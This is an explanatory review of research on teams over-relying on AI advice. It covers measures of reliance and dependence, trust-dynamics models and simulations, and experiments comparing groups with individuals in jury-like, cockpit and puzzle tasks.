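# Over-reliance on AI advice in teams: how dependence forms, changes over time and can end in disillusionment

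## What over-reliance means and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI advice means following it when it is wrong. Most experiments on over-reliance have studied people who decide alone. Groups that decide together, such as juries, admissions committees and project teams, can accept bad advice for reasons that a lone user does not have, for example to settle an argument.

Suppose three strangers in an online chatroom read a criminal defendant's profile, which lists his age, the charge and his earlier offences. They must agree on whether he will commit another crime within two years. A computer model predicts that he will. One of them thinks the model is right, another points out that he has only one earlier offence, and the third is undecided. After a few messages, the third suggests going with the model and the doubter gives in. The group submits "will reoffend", but the defendant did not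 reoffend within the two years.

The story is invented, but its set-up comes from *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 326 people online and had some work alone and others in groups of two or three. The model was COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that states including Florida, New York and California have used. When one group got stuck, a member wrote "let's just go with the machine". Chiang and colleagues do not report whether the model was right in that case. On average, the groups' final answers matched the model's in 68% of the cases where the model was wrong.

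### Reliance, trust and dependence

Reliance is how far people's final answers follow AI advice. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is what people believe or feel about the AI. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with logic puzzles, uses John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The group in the chatroom certainly relied on the model, but it is less clear whether anybody trusted it, since they may just have wanted to finish.

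Trust scores predict behaviour, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores explained less than a fifth of the variation in agreement with the AI. People with lower scores made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

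Behaviour can also change without a change in trust. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people fact-checked claims that each combined three smaller facts. Participants who had to judge the smaller facts themselves gave the same final answer as the AI 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 80% to 83% for those who did not. Their answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, also describes people who rely on an AI without trusting it, for instance because they are obeying authority, as an employee might when a manager has told the team to use the system.

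People are dependent on an AI when their performance, effort or confidence falls after it is taken away. The chatroom experiment could not detect dependence because nobody took the model away. People's own reports are weaker evidence than such a test. Students in *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), a study of debate teams that prepared with a language model, said they felt more dependent the more they used it. Their answers do not show how well they would have debated without it.

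*Offloading Score* (2026) comes closer by measuring how much of a task users hand over to the AI and comparing this with what they can recall afterwards. People who handed over more tended to recall less, although the correlation was weak (−0.145). For most users, the paper defines over-reliance as the level of handing over at which recall drops below 0.33. This is a different sense of the word, since it does not matter whether the AI was right, and in the terms above it has more to do with dependence. One cluster of people handed over a lot and still understood their work well. They seem to have been using the tool to learn.

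How people use the AI matters as well as how much they use it. In reflective use, they set a purpose, form their own view, check the output and revise how they use the AI. In uncritical use, they adopt the output with little or no checking or reworking. An AI teammate is an AI system that takes part in a group's conversation as a member, rather than a tool that one person consults. COMPAS was closer to a tool, because a bot posted its prediction as the first message in the chat and the discussion that followed was between people.

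### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Early research dealt mainly with aircraft cockpits, where pilots can act on a false alarm or miss a fault because no alarm has sounded. In one test, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced its power.

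Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms people. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey.

The two tendencies are opposites, but the same team could easily show both, one while the AI seems reliable and the other after it makes a visible mistake. Neither label explains much. People who follow wrong advice in an experiment have over-relied on it, but showing that they did so out of bias takes further evidence, because they may have had no better information or no time.

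### Two ways to count over-reliance

The 68% in the chatroom experiment comes from a simple count. Chiang and colleagues took all the cases on which the model was wrong and worked out how often the final answer was the same as the model's. They counted under-reliance in the same way, from the cases on which the model was right:

- Over-reliance = wrong AI recommendations that match the final answer ÷ all wrong AI recommendations
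- Under-reliance = correct AI recommendations that differ from the final answer ÷ all correct AI recommendations

This can be called the final-answer measure. It needs only the advice, the group's final answer and the correct answer. But the group may have held the wrong view before it saw the advice, in which case the AI did not mislead it.

Other researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then ask again. For over-reliance they look only at decisions where people started out right and the AI was wrong, and for under-reliance at decisions where people started out wrong and the AI was right. This is the changed-answer measure:

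- Over-reliance = initially correct answers abandoned after wrong advice ÷ all initially correct answers followed by wrong advice
- Under-reliance = initially wrong answers left uncorrected after correct advice ÷ all initially wrong answers followed by correct advice

Many papers report the complements of these figures. Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced the usual versions in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces them. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of initially correct answers that people keep after wrong advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct after good advice. Over-reliance is 1 − RSR, and under-reliance is 1 − RAIR. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) expresses much the same quantities as conditional probabilities for quiz teams with two AI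 teammates.

### One team, twenty decisions

Suppose a team makes 20 yes/no decisions, and the AI is wrong on 8 of them. The team's initial answer is right on 4 of those 8, and it switches to the AI's wrong answer on 1 of these. On the other 4, the team initially gives the same wrong answer as the AI. To measure under-reliance, we also need the 12 decisions where the AI is right. The team initially agrees with the AI on 9 of them and is wrong on 3, and it switches to the AI's answer on 2 of those 3.

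| AI's advice | Team's first answer | What the team did | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Kept its answer | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the AI's answer | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same as the AI | Kept its answer | 4 |
| Right | Right, same as the AI | Kept its answer | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Switched to the AI's answer | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Kept its answer | 1 |

The team's final answer matches the AI's on 5 of the 8 wrong recommendations, so over-reliance is 5/8, or 62.5%, by the final-answer measure. The changed-answer measure includes only the 4 decisions where the team was right at first. The team switched to the AI's wrong answer on 1 of these, so over-reliance by this measure is 1/4, or 25%.

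Under-reliance is 1/12, or 8.3%, by the final-answer measure and 1/3, or 33.3%, by the changed-answer measure. The choice of measure therefore affects which problem the team appears to have, as well as its size. By the final-answer measure, the team's main fault is that it follows the AI too readily, but by the changed-answer measure, it is slightly too reluctant to follow the AI.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists a third version of the formulas, which divides each kind of error by all the decisions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The example has 7 such decisions, so over-reliance and under-reliance are each 1/7, or 14.3%.

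None of these percentages shows whether the AI helped. The team got 14 decisions right with the AI and would have got 13 right without it. The AI alone got 12 right. A team can look badly over-reliant on the final-answer measure and still be better off with the AI.

### Why the gap matters

The figures of 62.5% and 25% differ only because the final-answer measure counts wrong answers that the team and the AI shared from the start as over-reliance, while the changed-answer measure leaves them out. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten count these cases as over-reliance, ten leave them out, and two use another scheme.

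Comparing headline figures directly can therefore be badly misleading. Chiang and colleagues report over-reliance of 68%, and Gor and colleagues report 1.7%. The participants and tasks were very different (online workers judging defendants, experienced quiz players answering trivia), so the measure is only part of the explanation. It is hard to say how large a part, because the chatroom groups saw the model's prediction from the beginning and never gave a first answer, so the changed-answer measure cannot be calculated for them.

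Comparing people who had AI help with people who had none gives some idea of how much the final-answer measure can overstate the AI's influence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 76 test items the AI had answered wrongly with low confidence. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Yet people given one form of assistance were about 5 percentage points more accurate on these items than people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Presumably many of those who gave the AI's wrong answer would have got the item wrong anyway.

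The changed-answer measure has problems too. It rests on fewer cases, so a single switch moved the figure in the example from 0% to 25%. It also requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may make them harder to sway, whereas teams at work often ask the AI first and think afterwards. And it leaves out cases where a wrong recommendation agrees with a team's wrong hunch, even though that agreement may end a discussion in which somebody would have spotted the mistake. The changed-answer measure is better for showing whether advice changed people's minds, while the final-answer measure is more useful for showing how often final answers match bad advice, whatever the reason, so ideally a study would report both.

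Some papers report how often people succeed in overriding wrong advice instead of how often they fail, which makes results harder to compare. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when the AI gave no explanation and in 37.7% when it did, a difference well within chance. About 60% of the wrong advice was therefore not successfully corrected, which is closer to the 68% for the chatroom groups than the success rates suggest.

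### Weight of advice

Yes/no counts do not work for estimates, such as a budget or a delivery date. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

- Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Say a team first thinks that a project will take 100 days. The AI's estimate is 140, and the team settles on 130. It has moved 30 days out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the team ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that it adopted the advice completely. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would leave it undefined whenever a team ignored the advice.)

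The weight shows how far a team moved, but not whether it should have. If the project actually takes 100 days, the team relied on the AI too much, and if it takes 150, too little. When the AI's estimate equals the team's own, the fraction is undefined, so this measure, like the changed-answer measure, leaves out mistakes that the team and the AI share.

Every measure so far also assumes there is a right answer to compare with. Teams now often ask AI systems for drafts, plans or summaries, which can be partly right, or good for one purpose and poor for another. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for that kind of output.

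### Enthusiasm, dependence, disillusionment: a claim to test

Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have usually measured reliance in one-off encounters, as most of these experiments do, and have paid much less attention to how it develops. But the worry about teams is largely that reliance will develop in stages, with a team starting out enthusiastic, accepting more and more advice without checking it, coming to need the AI, and then losing faith in it when it fails.

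*Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review, warns that teams can lose expertise by depending too much on AI, and that they can become frustrated and distrustful when the AI's output falls short of their goals. It lists these as separate risks and does not argue that one leads to the other. The idea that dependence forms, changes over time and ends in disillusionment is a hypothesis, and each step needs its own evidence.

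Initial enthusiasm should appear as high trust or high expectations before the team has seen much of the AI's performance, and as heavy reliance soon afterwards. To detect it, researchers need a measurement from the first session. At least one study found the opposite. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), 12 teams worked over three sessions with a supposed AI teammate that a hidden person controlled. In the first session, they rated it as less helpful than other teams rated a human in the same role. By the third session that difference was negligible, and trust had risen from each session to the next.

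Testing for dependence requires taking the AI away and measuring how the team performs, because heavy use alone doesn't establish it. A drop in performance should be interpreted carefully, since almost any team will do worse when it loses a useful tool. It is more informative to compare the team's performance without the AI to its performance before it had the AI, or to that of similar teams that never had it. If the team now does worse than that, it has lost an ability it used to have.

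Disillusionment is a fall in trust or use after the AI has failed to meet earlier expectations. To show it, researchers would need to record what the team expected, a failure the team noticed, and a later fall in trust or use. Use can also decline because the novelty has worn off or the work has changed, or because the team has learned to stop following wrong advice while still following correct advice. A team that starts rejecting correct advice as well has moved from over-reliance to under-reliance.

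Establishing the sequence requires observing the same teams over time, even if there is evidence for each step separately. A single survey could find eager users in some companies and disappointed ones in others without any team having gone from one state to the other. The steps may also interfere with each other. A team that actually needs the AI may keep using it long after it has stopped trusting it.

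Over-reliance can become harder to notice as AI advice improves. In the chatroom experiment the model was right on only 56.7% of the profiles, and in *Knowing About Knowing* the advice was right on two thirds of the puzzles, so participants often met errors. A team whose AI errs once in a hundred decisions may go for weeks without meeting one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking can then take more effort, because inspectors are especially likely to miss things that rarely occur. The remaining errors can also be harder to recognise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. One of the 272 specialists surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the plausible opinion that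 people lose their suspicion over time precisely because these systems are nearly accurate. Better advice can still mean fewer mistakes overall. A team that blindly follows an AI with a 1% error rate gets one decision in a hundred wrong, while the team in the example above got six wrong out of twenty. But the team that follows blindly would still have an over-reliance of 100%, and the failure that might have made it more careful could come very late or pass unnoticed.

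## Theories and simulations of how reliance grows and breaks

A team's reliance on AI can grow through each member's experience with the system and through the members' influence on one another. Some explanations are verbal theories, and others are equations or computer simulations. Most cover only one step, such as why people stop checking the AI's advice, and don't explain what happens next.

### How one person comes to rely on AI

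Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, argue that satisfactory early results give users a positive image of an AI, which can lead them to over-rely on it. They draw on earlier studies of designers and have no new data. For example, an analyst who checks an AI's first few contract summaries and finds them accurate may conclude that it is good at the job. But even a mediocre AI can make a good first impression. One that is right 80% of the time will get its first five answers all right about one time in three.

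The system also saves her effort. It summarises in seconds a contract that takes her half an hour to read, but the only way to check the summary properly is to read the contract. If she checks every summary, she saves no effort. She therefore has a reason to check less, which is one way reliance can grow even when trust in the AI does not.

Once she stops reading the contracts, she learns only of errors that come back to her, for example through a client's complaint, and all the others look like successes. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, mentions an extreme case in which the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew stepping in. People can learn how far to believe an AI when they get good feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants became much better at this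 within 50 trials, but they found out immediately whether the AI had been right. According to the paper, learning is likely to be harder when that information comes late or never. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) points out that users who can't verify the answers have to go by what they can observe, including how the system communicates.

Eventually the analyst may meet an error she can't miss, say a summary that leaves out a termination clause and costs her firm money. Her reaction will depend on what she expected. If she thought one summary in ten had a flaw, this is one of them. If she had come to believe the system didn't make mistakes, she will have to reconsider all the summaries she never checked.

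This is probably the best argument for the three-step sequence, because the lack of feedback that lets reliance grow also inflates expectations, which a later failure then disappoints. Somebody still has to notice the failure.

### What changes in a group

People in a team may also check less because they expect somebody else to do it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term best known for explaining why bystanders are slower to help when other people are around. Suppose an analyst working alone would check 90% of the AI's summaries, but each member of a team of four checks only 30%. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one of them checks a given summary is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, so the team checks fewer summaries than the lone analyst would. The team would still check more than the lone analyst if each member checked more than 44%. The remark "let's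 just go with the machine" in the chatroom experiment would fit diffusion of responsibility, but it would fit impatience just as well.

Members may also put less effort into the task as a whole. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* gives a formal economic model of how this can harm everyone. In the model, people who work something out for themselves learn about their own case and add a little to what the community knows, but AI recommendations replace some of that effort. Each person gets a good answer for less work and doesn't consider the knowledge that others lose. If people readily cut their effort and the AI is accurate enough, the community's shared knowledge can collapse. The model describes an economy, but a team has a similar incentive problem, because an analyst who looks up a clause herself can also tell her colleagues about it. The harm in the model comes from accurate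 advice, so it could occur without over-reliance.

A third problem concerns who knows what. Teams divide knowledge as well as work. One member knows the client, another knows tax law, and the rest only need to know whom to ask. Daniel Wegner and colleagues named this arrangement transactive memory in 1985. It has three parts: specialisation (members know different things and recognise each other's expertise), credibility (they trust that expertise) and coordination (they divide the work accordingly).

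An AI is hard to fit into such a system because its users can't easily tell where its knowledge ends. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 knowledge workers, who often asked a generative AI before asking a colleague. They had a general idea of what it was good at, but one complained that "it always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". The AI also recognised its users' expertise only temporarily, whereas people in a human team remember which colleague is a tax lawyer and bring her the tax questions.

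The interviewees said they checked the AI's factual claims but felt little need to check what people told them, especially people senior to them. If a manager passes on an AI's answer as her own, her colleagues may therefore trust it as they trust her and miss its errors. Meske and colleagues also cite research in which people assumed that they themselves used AI mainly for inspiration while others used it to outsource their work. Team members could therefore misjudge how well their colleagues understand the work they hand in. The interviews were mostly about individuals and their AI tools, though, so they don't show how often any of this happens in teams.

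Argote and Ren (2012) describe a simulation in which transactive memory, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what, was more valuable when problems changed and knowledge went out of date than when problems stayed the same. A team whose members have stopped consulting each other might therefore lose track of who knows what and still manage well until it gets an unfamiliar job.

### Calibration: trust that follows performance

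Lee and See start from the idea that trust should match what a system can do, and they call this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models, where an overtrusting user may accept invented facts and an undertrusting one gets little use out of the system.

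The resolution and specificity of trust matter as well as its calibration. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a team trusts a 70% accurate system almost as much as a 95% accurate one. A team with highly specific trust might rely on an AI to draft letters but not to add up figures, a difference that a single questionnaire score for "trust in the AI" would not show.

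Lee and See describe a loop in which people form beliefs about a system from what they see of its performance and what others say about it. These beliefs shape their trust, their trust influences whether they intend to rely on the system, and using it gives them more to observe. Workload, lack of time and confidence in their own ability also affect whether they actually rely on it.

If trust follows observed performance, as the calibration account holds, teams need not go through a fixed sequence of enthusiasm, dependence and disillusionment. Suppose two teams use the same AI, which is right 85% of the time, but one expects it to be nearly perfect and the other expects it to be useless. Under the calibration account, the first team's trust should fall and the second team's should rise until they roughly agree. Under the fixed sequence, both teams should start out enthusiastic and end up disappointed.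 The 12 teams whose trust in a supposed AI teammate rose over three sessions fit the calibration account better.

Under the calibration account, trust should also rise again after disillusionment if an update makes the AI more accurate and the team notices. A fall in trust can be good, too, because the team that expected near-perfection was wrong, and its disappointment brings its trust closer to the level the AI's accuracy warrants.

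In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that tracked people's trust as they worked with an AI, trust hardly changed when the AI got worse. The users may not have noticed the decline, which would make the result compatible with the calibration account's claim that trust follows performance. But the same explanation could cover any case where trust fails to change, so a fair test of the account has to record what people saw of the AI's performance.

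### The Beta model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn the idea that trust follows performance into an equation. They represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, and use its average as the prediction:

- Trust = a ÷ (a + b)
- a = 1 + (success weight × number of successes)
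- b = 1 + (failure weight × number of failures)

The starting values of 1 are a simplification that puts trust at 0.50 before the person has seen any successes or failures. Guo and Yang estimate the starting values and the two weights separately for each person. In their data, failures generally had the larger weight. The following example uses illustrative weights of 1 for success and 3 for failure.

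| What the person has seen | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 successes | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Then 1 failure | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Then 27 more successes | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Then a second failure | 36 | 7 | 0.84 |

Trust first reaches 0.90 after eight successes, but after one failure it takes 27 more successes to return to that level. Trust is 0.90 when a is nine times b, and each failure adds 3 to b, so a has to grow by 27 to make up for it. To hold trust at 0.90 in the long run, the AI would have to be right 27 times out of 28, or about 96% of the time.

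In general, if the AI is right with a constant probability r, trust settles at:

- Long-run trust = (r × success weight) ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With the weights above, an AI that is right 90% of the time ends up with trust of 0.75. If we read trust as an estimate of how often the AI is right, this person will keep underestimating it however much experience she gets. Trust settles at 0.90 only if the weights are equal. So in this model trust follows performance but usually doesn't become well calibrated.

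The second failure in the table does much less damage than the first because the person has more experience to weigh against it. After 98 successes in a row, trust is 0.99. One failure lowers it to 0.96, and it would take 33 consecutive failures to push it below 0.5.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each did 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with four drones. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. This is a good result, but Guo and Yang had adapted the older models to leave out information about users' behaviour. Their own model also used participants' ratings after each of the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. Not everyone behaved as the equation predicts. Some people's trust swung up and down, and four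 participants reported very low trust almost throughout.

The model can produce the first step of the hypothesised sequence, since a few early successes are enough to create high trust. It can also produce a decline. Someone who starts with a = 9 and b = 1, perhaps because of glowing reports from colleagues, has an initial trust of 0.90. If the AI is then right 80% of the time, her trust will fall towards 0.57. This decline happens only if the AI is worse than she expected. If it is better, her trust will rise and stay up. In either case, trust eventually levels off.

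The model does not cover dependence. It includes nothing about skill or effort, so it can't predict how a person would perform if the AI were taken away. It predicts how much trust people report, not whether they follow the advice. It also can't represent a sudden loss of faith after a long run of good results, which is what people often mean by disillusionment.

Guo and Yang also assume that the AI's reliability never changes and that people see immediately whether it succeeded. The second assumption matters a lot for the analyst who has stopped reading contracts. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and she counts every error she misses as a success. If she notices half of the errors, her trust will settle at 0.86 instead of 0.75. If she notices one in ten, it will settle at 0.97, which is higher than the AI's actual reliability. If higher trust also leads her to check less, she will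 notice even fewer errors, and her trust will rise further. Guo and Yang's equations don't include this loop, but it follows naturally if missing feedback is added to them.

### A simulated boom and decline

While the Beta model deals with one person's trust, *AI-Human Learning Systems*, by Patrick Figge, Edward Anderson and Kyle Lewis (*Strategic Organization*, 2026), simulates the knowledge and productivity of whole teams. According to *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, a summary by the McCombs School of Business, AI raised a simulated team's productivity to 12.5 times its starting level under typical settings. Productivity began to fall after about six months, and three years later it was only three times the starting level.

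The simulation covers five years and tracks individual knowledge, the team's collective knowledge and the AI's knowledge. It draws on earlier work with software engineering teams. It assumes that individual and collective learning depend on each other, so people learn more slowly when the team has little shared knowledge.

In the simulation, AI first helps people get better at their own jobs, which also helps the team. But they become so specialised that they struggle to discuss their work with each other, and their shared understanding of the project decays. According to the McCombs School of Business, collective knowledge "dropped below collective forgetting" after five weeks, which presumably means that the team was forgetting faster than it learned. Productivity kept rising for months afterwards. Anderson, in *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, adds that AI can also take over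 tasks that used to build and maintain shared knowledge.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how output can rise while shared knowledge falls. Suppose a team has 100 units of shared knowledge. It forgets 5% of this each week and replaces the lost 5 units through conversation. After the team adopts AI, its members talk less and replace only 3 units a week. The stock drops to 98, then to 96.1, and eventually levels off at 60. The team's output still rises because each member is quickly getting better at her own job. The damage appears in the output only when those individual gains slow.

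After rising, the simulated team's productivity falls because its members understand each other's work less well. This pattern looks a bit like enthusiasm followed by disillusionment, but it can happen without bad advice or any loss of faith in the AI. The team still ends up three times as productive as it began. The McCombs School of Business does not report how productive a simulated team without AI would have been by then, so it is unclear whether this team would have been better off without AI.

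Jin Gerlach and Don Lange's theory comes closer to linking dependence with later failure. As the University of Passau's *Study on knowledge loss due to AI* explains, employees use their expertise less while an AI does the work, and they forget it or leave the company. New hires also learn less. When conditions change and the AI becomes outdated, the company has lost expertise it needs to repair the AI.

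The figures of 12.5 and three were calculated from rules the researchers chose for how people learn, forget and communicate, not measured in real teams. The simulation shows that a boom and a decline can follow from a few fairly plausible assumptions, and that the trouble could start long before anybody sees it in the output. It can't show that the assumptions hold in a particular workplace. In the invented example, a weekly meeting that restored the missing 2 units of learning would prevent the decline entirely.

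The assumption that AI makes communication worse is especially open to question. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) draws on a pilot study to suggest that researchers who each work with their own AI may end up in "AI-induced silos", but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Meske and colleagues cite a 2023 study with a contrary finding, that access to an AI's knowledge led team members to share more suggestions and information with each other. *A Dynamic Model of Individual and Collective Learning Amid Disruption* (Anderson and Lewis, 2014) simulated organisations hit by events such as staff turnover and reorganisation. It found that disruptions to individual learning could be beneficial in the long run, while disruptions to collective learning did harm in both the short and the long run. If the newer simulation works in a similar way, its conclusions depend heavily on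 whether AI really does disrupt collective learning.

In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams of 2 to 10 members and compared the results with a meta-analysis of human-robot experiments. The simulation ranked the influences on trust in much the same order as the meta-analysis (a rank correlation of 0.833), but only four of the eight effect sizes fell within the expected range. Trust was highest, at 73.2, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where only 33.4% of tasks succeeded, and lowest, at 38.2, in the scenario with the highest productivity.

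In the Beta model, with the same weights as before, trust in a robot that failed two times out of three would end up at about 0.14. Kalluri's simulation differs partly because it assumes that transparency and communication continue to repair trust after each failure. As a result, trust gained over time outweighed trust lost, whereas the meta-analysis had found that failures lower trust more than successes raise it. The repair assumption may be too generous. Kalluri cites experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the repair strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored trust after a robot had failed three times.

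## Experiments comparing groups with individuals

A second person could catch a mistake in AI advice that the first misses, or each could leave the checking to the other. Three experiments comparing groups with people working alone had different results. Pairs monitoring a simulated flight made as many errors as individuals, groups predicting reoffending followed wrong advice more often, and groups solving logic puzzles were harder to mislead.

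### Flight crews

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in simulated cockpits and distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automation fails to report it. In a commission error, which is a kind of over-reliance, they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or even though other instruments contradict it.

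*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who worked alone. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

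Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the gauges or the map.

Excessive trust does not explain this over-reliance, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They may have over-relied on it because the joystick kept them busy. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

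Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss unannounced events. If two people checked independently and each would follow 65% of the wrong instructions, both would follow the same one only 42% of the time. When a crew does no better than one person, its members are probably each checking less, noticing the same things or keeping quiet about what they notice.

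Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem the automation has not reported.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether pilots check automation more when they feel accountable. Those who felt accountable for how they worked with it double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But trying to make pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, so careful pilots may just feel more accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming instrument readings that had not been there, so a crew member who sincerely reports having checked may be wrong.

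### Groups that followed the AI more

In Chiang and colleagues' chatroom experiment, participants first practised judging eight defendants and then learned whether each had reoffended. The COMPAS model was right about five of the eight, so participants had seen it make mistakes. They then judged six more defendants without feedback. 93 people worked alone, and the rest worked in 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. The 93 included 22 people whom the researchers had moved from the group condition because their groups did not form in time. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 40 cents.

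| | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the model's | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The three differences in reliance were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Groups gained accuracy by following correct predictions more often, but lost about as much by following wrong ones more often, because the model was right only slightly more than half the time. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have got about 72% right and individuals 61%.

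In the chat logs, many groups began by saying whether they agreed with the model's prediction, which then became the reference point for the debate. Others formed their own view of the defendant and cited the prediction as support. Some used it as a tiebreaker, and some never mentioned it. Chiang and colleagues' three examples of tiebreaking come from only two groups, so it is hard to tell how common this was.

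A rough calculation suggests that tiebreaking could account for most of the extra reliance. People working alone matched the model's wrong predictions 53% of the time. If three such people judge independently and vote, their majority will match it only 54% of the time. But two such people will disagree on about half of the cases, and if they always resolve disagreements by following the model, they will match it 78% of the time. For the experiment's mixture of trios and pairs, this gives an over-reliance of 65%, close to the observed 68%. The same calculation gives an under-reliance of 23%, compared with the observed 24%.

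Real discussions were surely messier than this, and the agreement could be a coincidence. If the explanation is right, pairs should have followed the model much more often than trios. It would also mean groups can over-rely more than individuals even if no member checks less carefully.

The experiment offers little support for diffusion of responsibility. At the end, each participant divided the credit or blame for each answer among the model, any teammates and themselves. Group members gave the model more of the credit for correct answers than people working alone did. But after an adjustment for the number of parties sharing the blame, they did not blame the model significantly more, or themselves significantly less, for wrong answers. People may feel less responsible during a discussion than they admit afterwards.

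Discussion had some benefits. When groups correctly overrode the model, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). People working alone were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, but for groups the gap was 1.8 points. Groups whose members had judged defendants differently beforehand also relied less on the model, though they were no more accurate. Disagreement alone evidently didn't help them recognize when the model was wrong, which matters for a later study in which Chiang and the same colleagues used an AI devil's advocate to try to provoke disagreement.

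### Groups that followed the AI less

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite with logic puzzles. They gave 19 multiple-choice puzzles to 22 master's students working alone and to six groups of four. (Their test statistics fit seven groups better than six.) The "AI" was a mock-up with 13 right and six wrong answers prepared in advance. The researchers made the first nine answers right to win the participants' trust.

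Everyone first wrote down a private answer. People working alone then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide. Some groups also saw it then and had two minutes to discuss it. The other groups talked for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to reconsider.

Groups were significantly less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer after wrong advice, but the two did not differ significantly in how often they kept a wrong answer after correct advice. Groups' final accuracy was 79% when they saw the AI's answer before the discussion and 75% when they saw it afterwards, compared with 69% for individuals and 68% for the AI. At the end of the experiment, group members still trusted the AI more than individuals did, another case in which trust did not match reliance.

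The evidence that groups over-rely less on AI rests on few cases. With six wrong answers and six or seven groups, the AI could have misled a group about 40 times, and the measure counts only the cases in which the group started out right. The measure may also favour groups. Someone working alone can start out right by a lucky guess, but when a group of four starts out right, several members have often found the answer separately, so more people must be persuaded to accept the wrong advice.

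Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improves performance more than AI does. Groups did end up doing better than individuals who had the same AI, but the groups that talked before getting the AI's advice allow a more direct comparison of discussion and advice. Combining their members' private answers gave 38 errors. The groups made 32 errors after discussion and 19 after the AI's advice. The advice seems to have helped more than the first discussion, although the groups also had an extra minute to talk.

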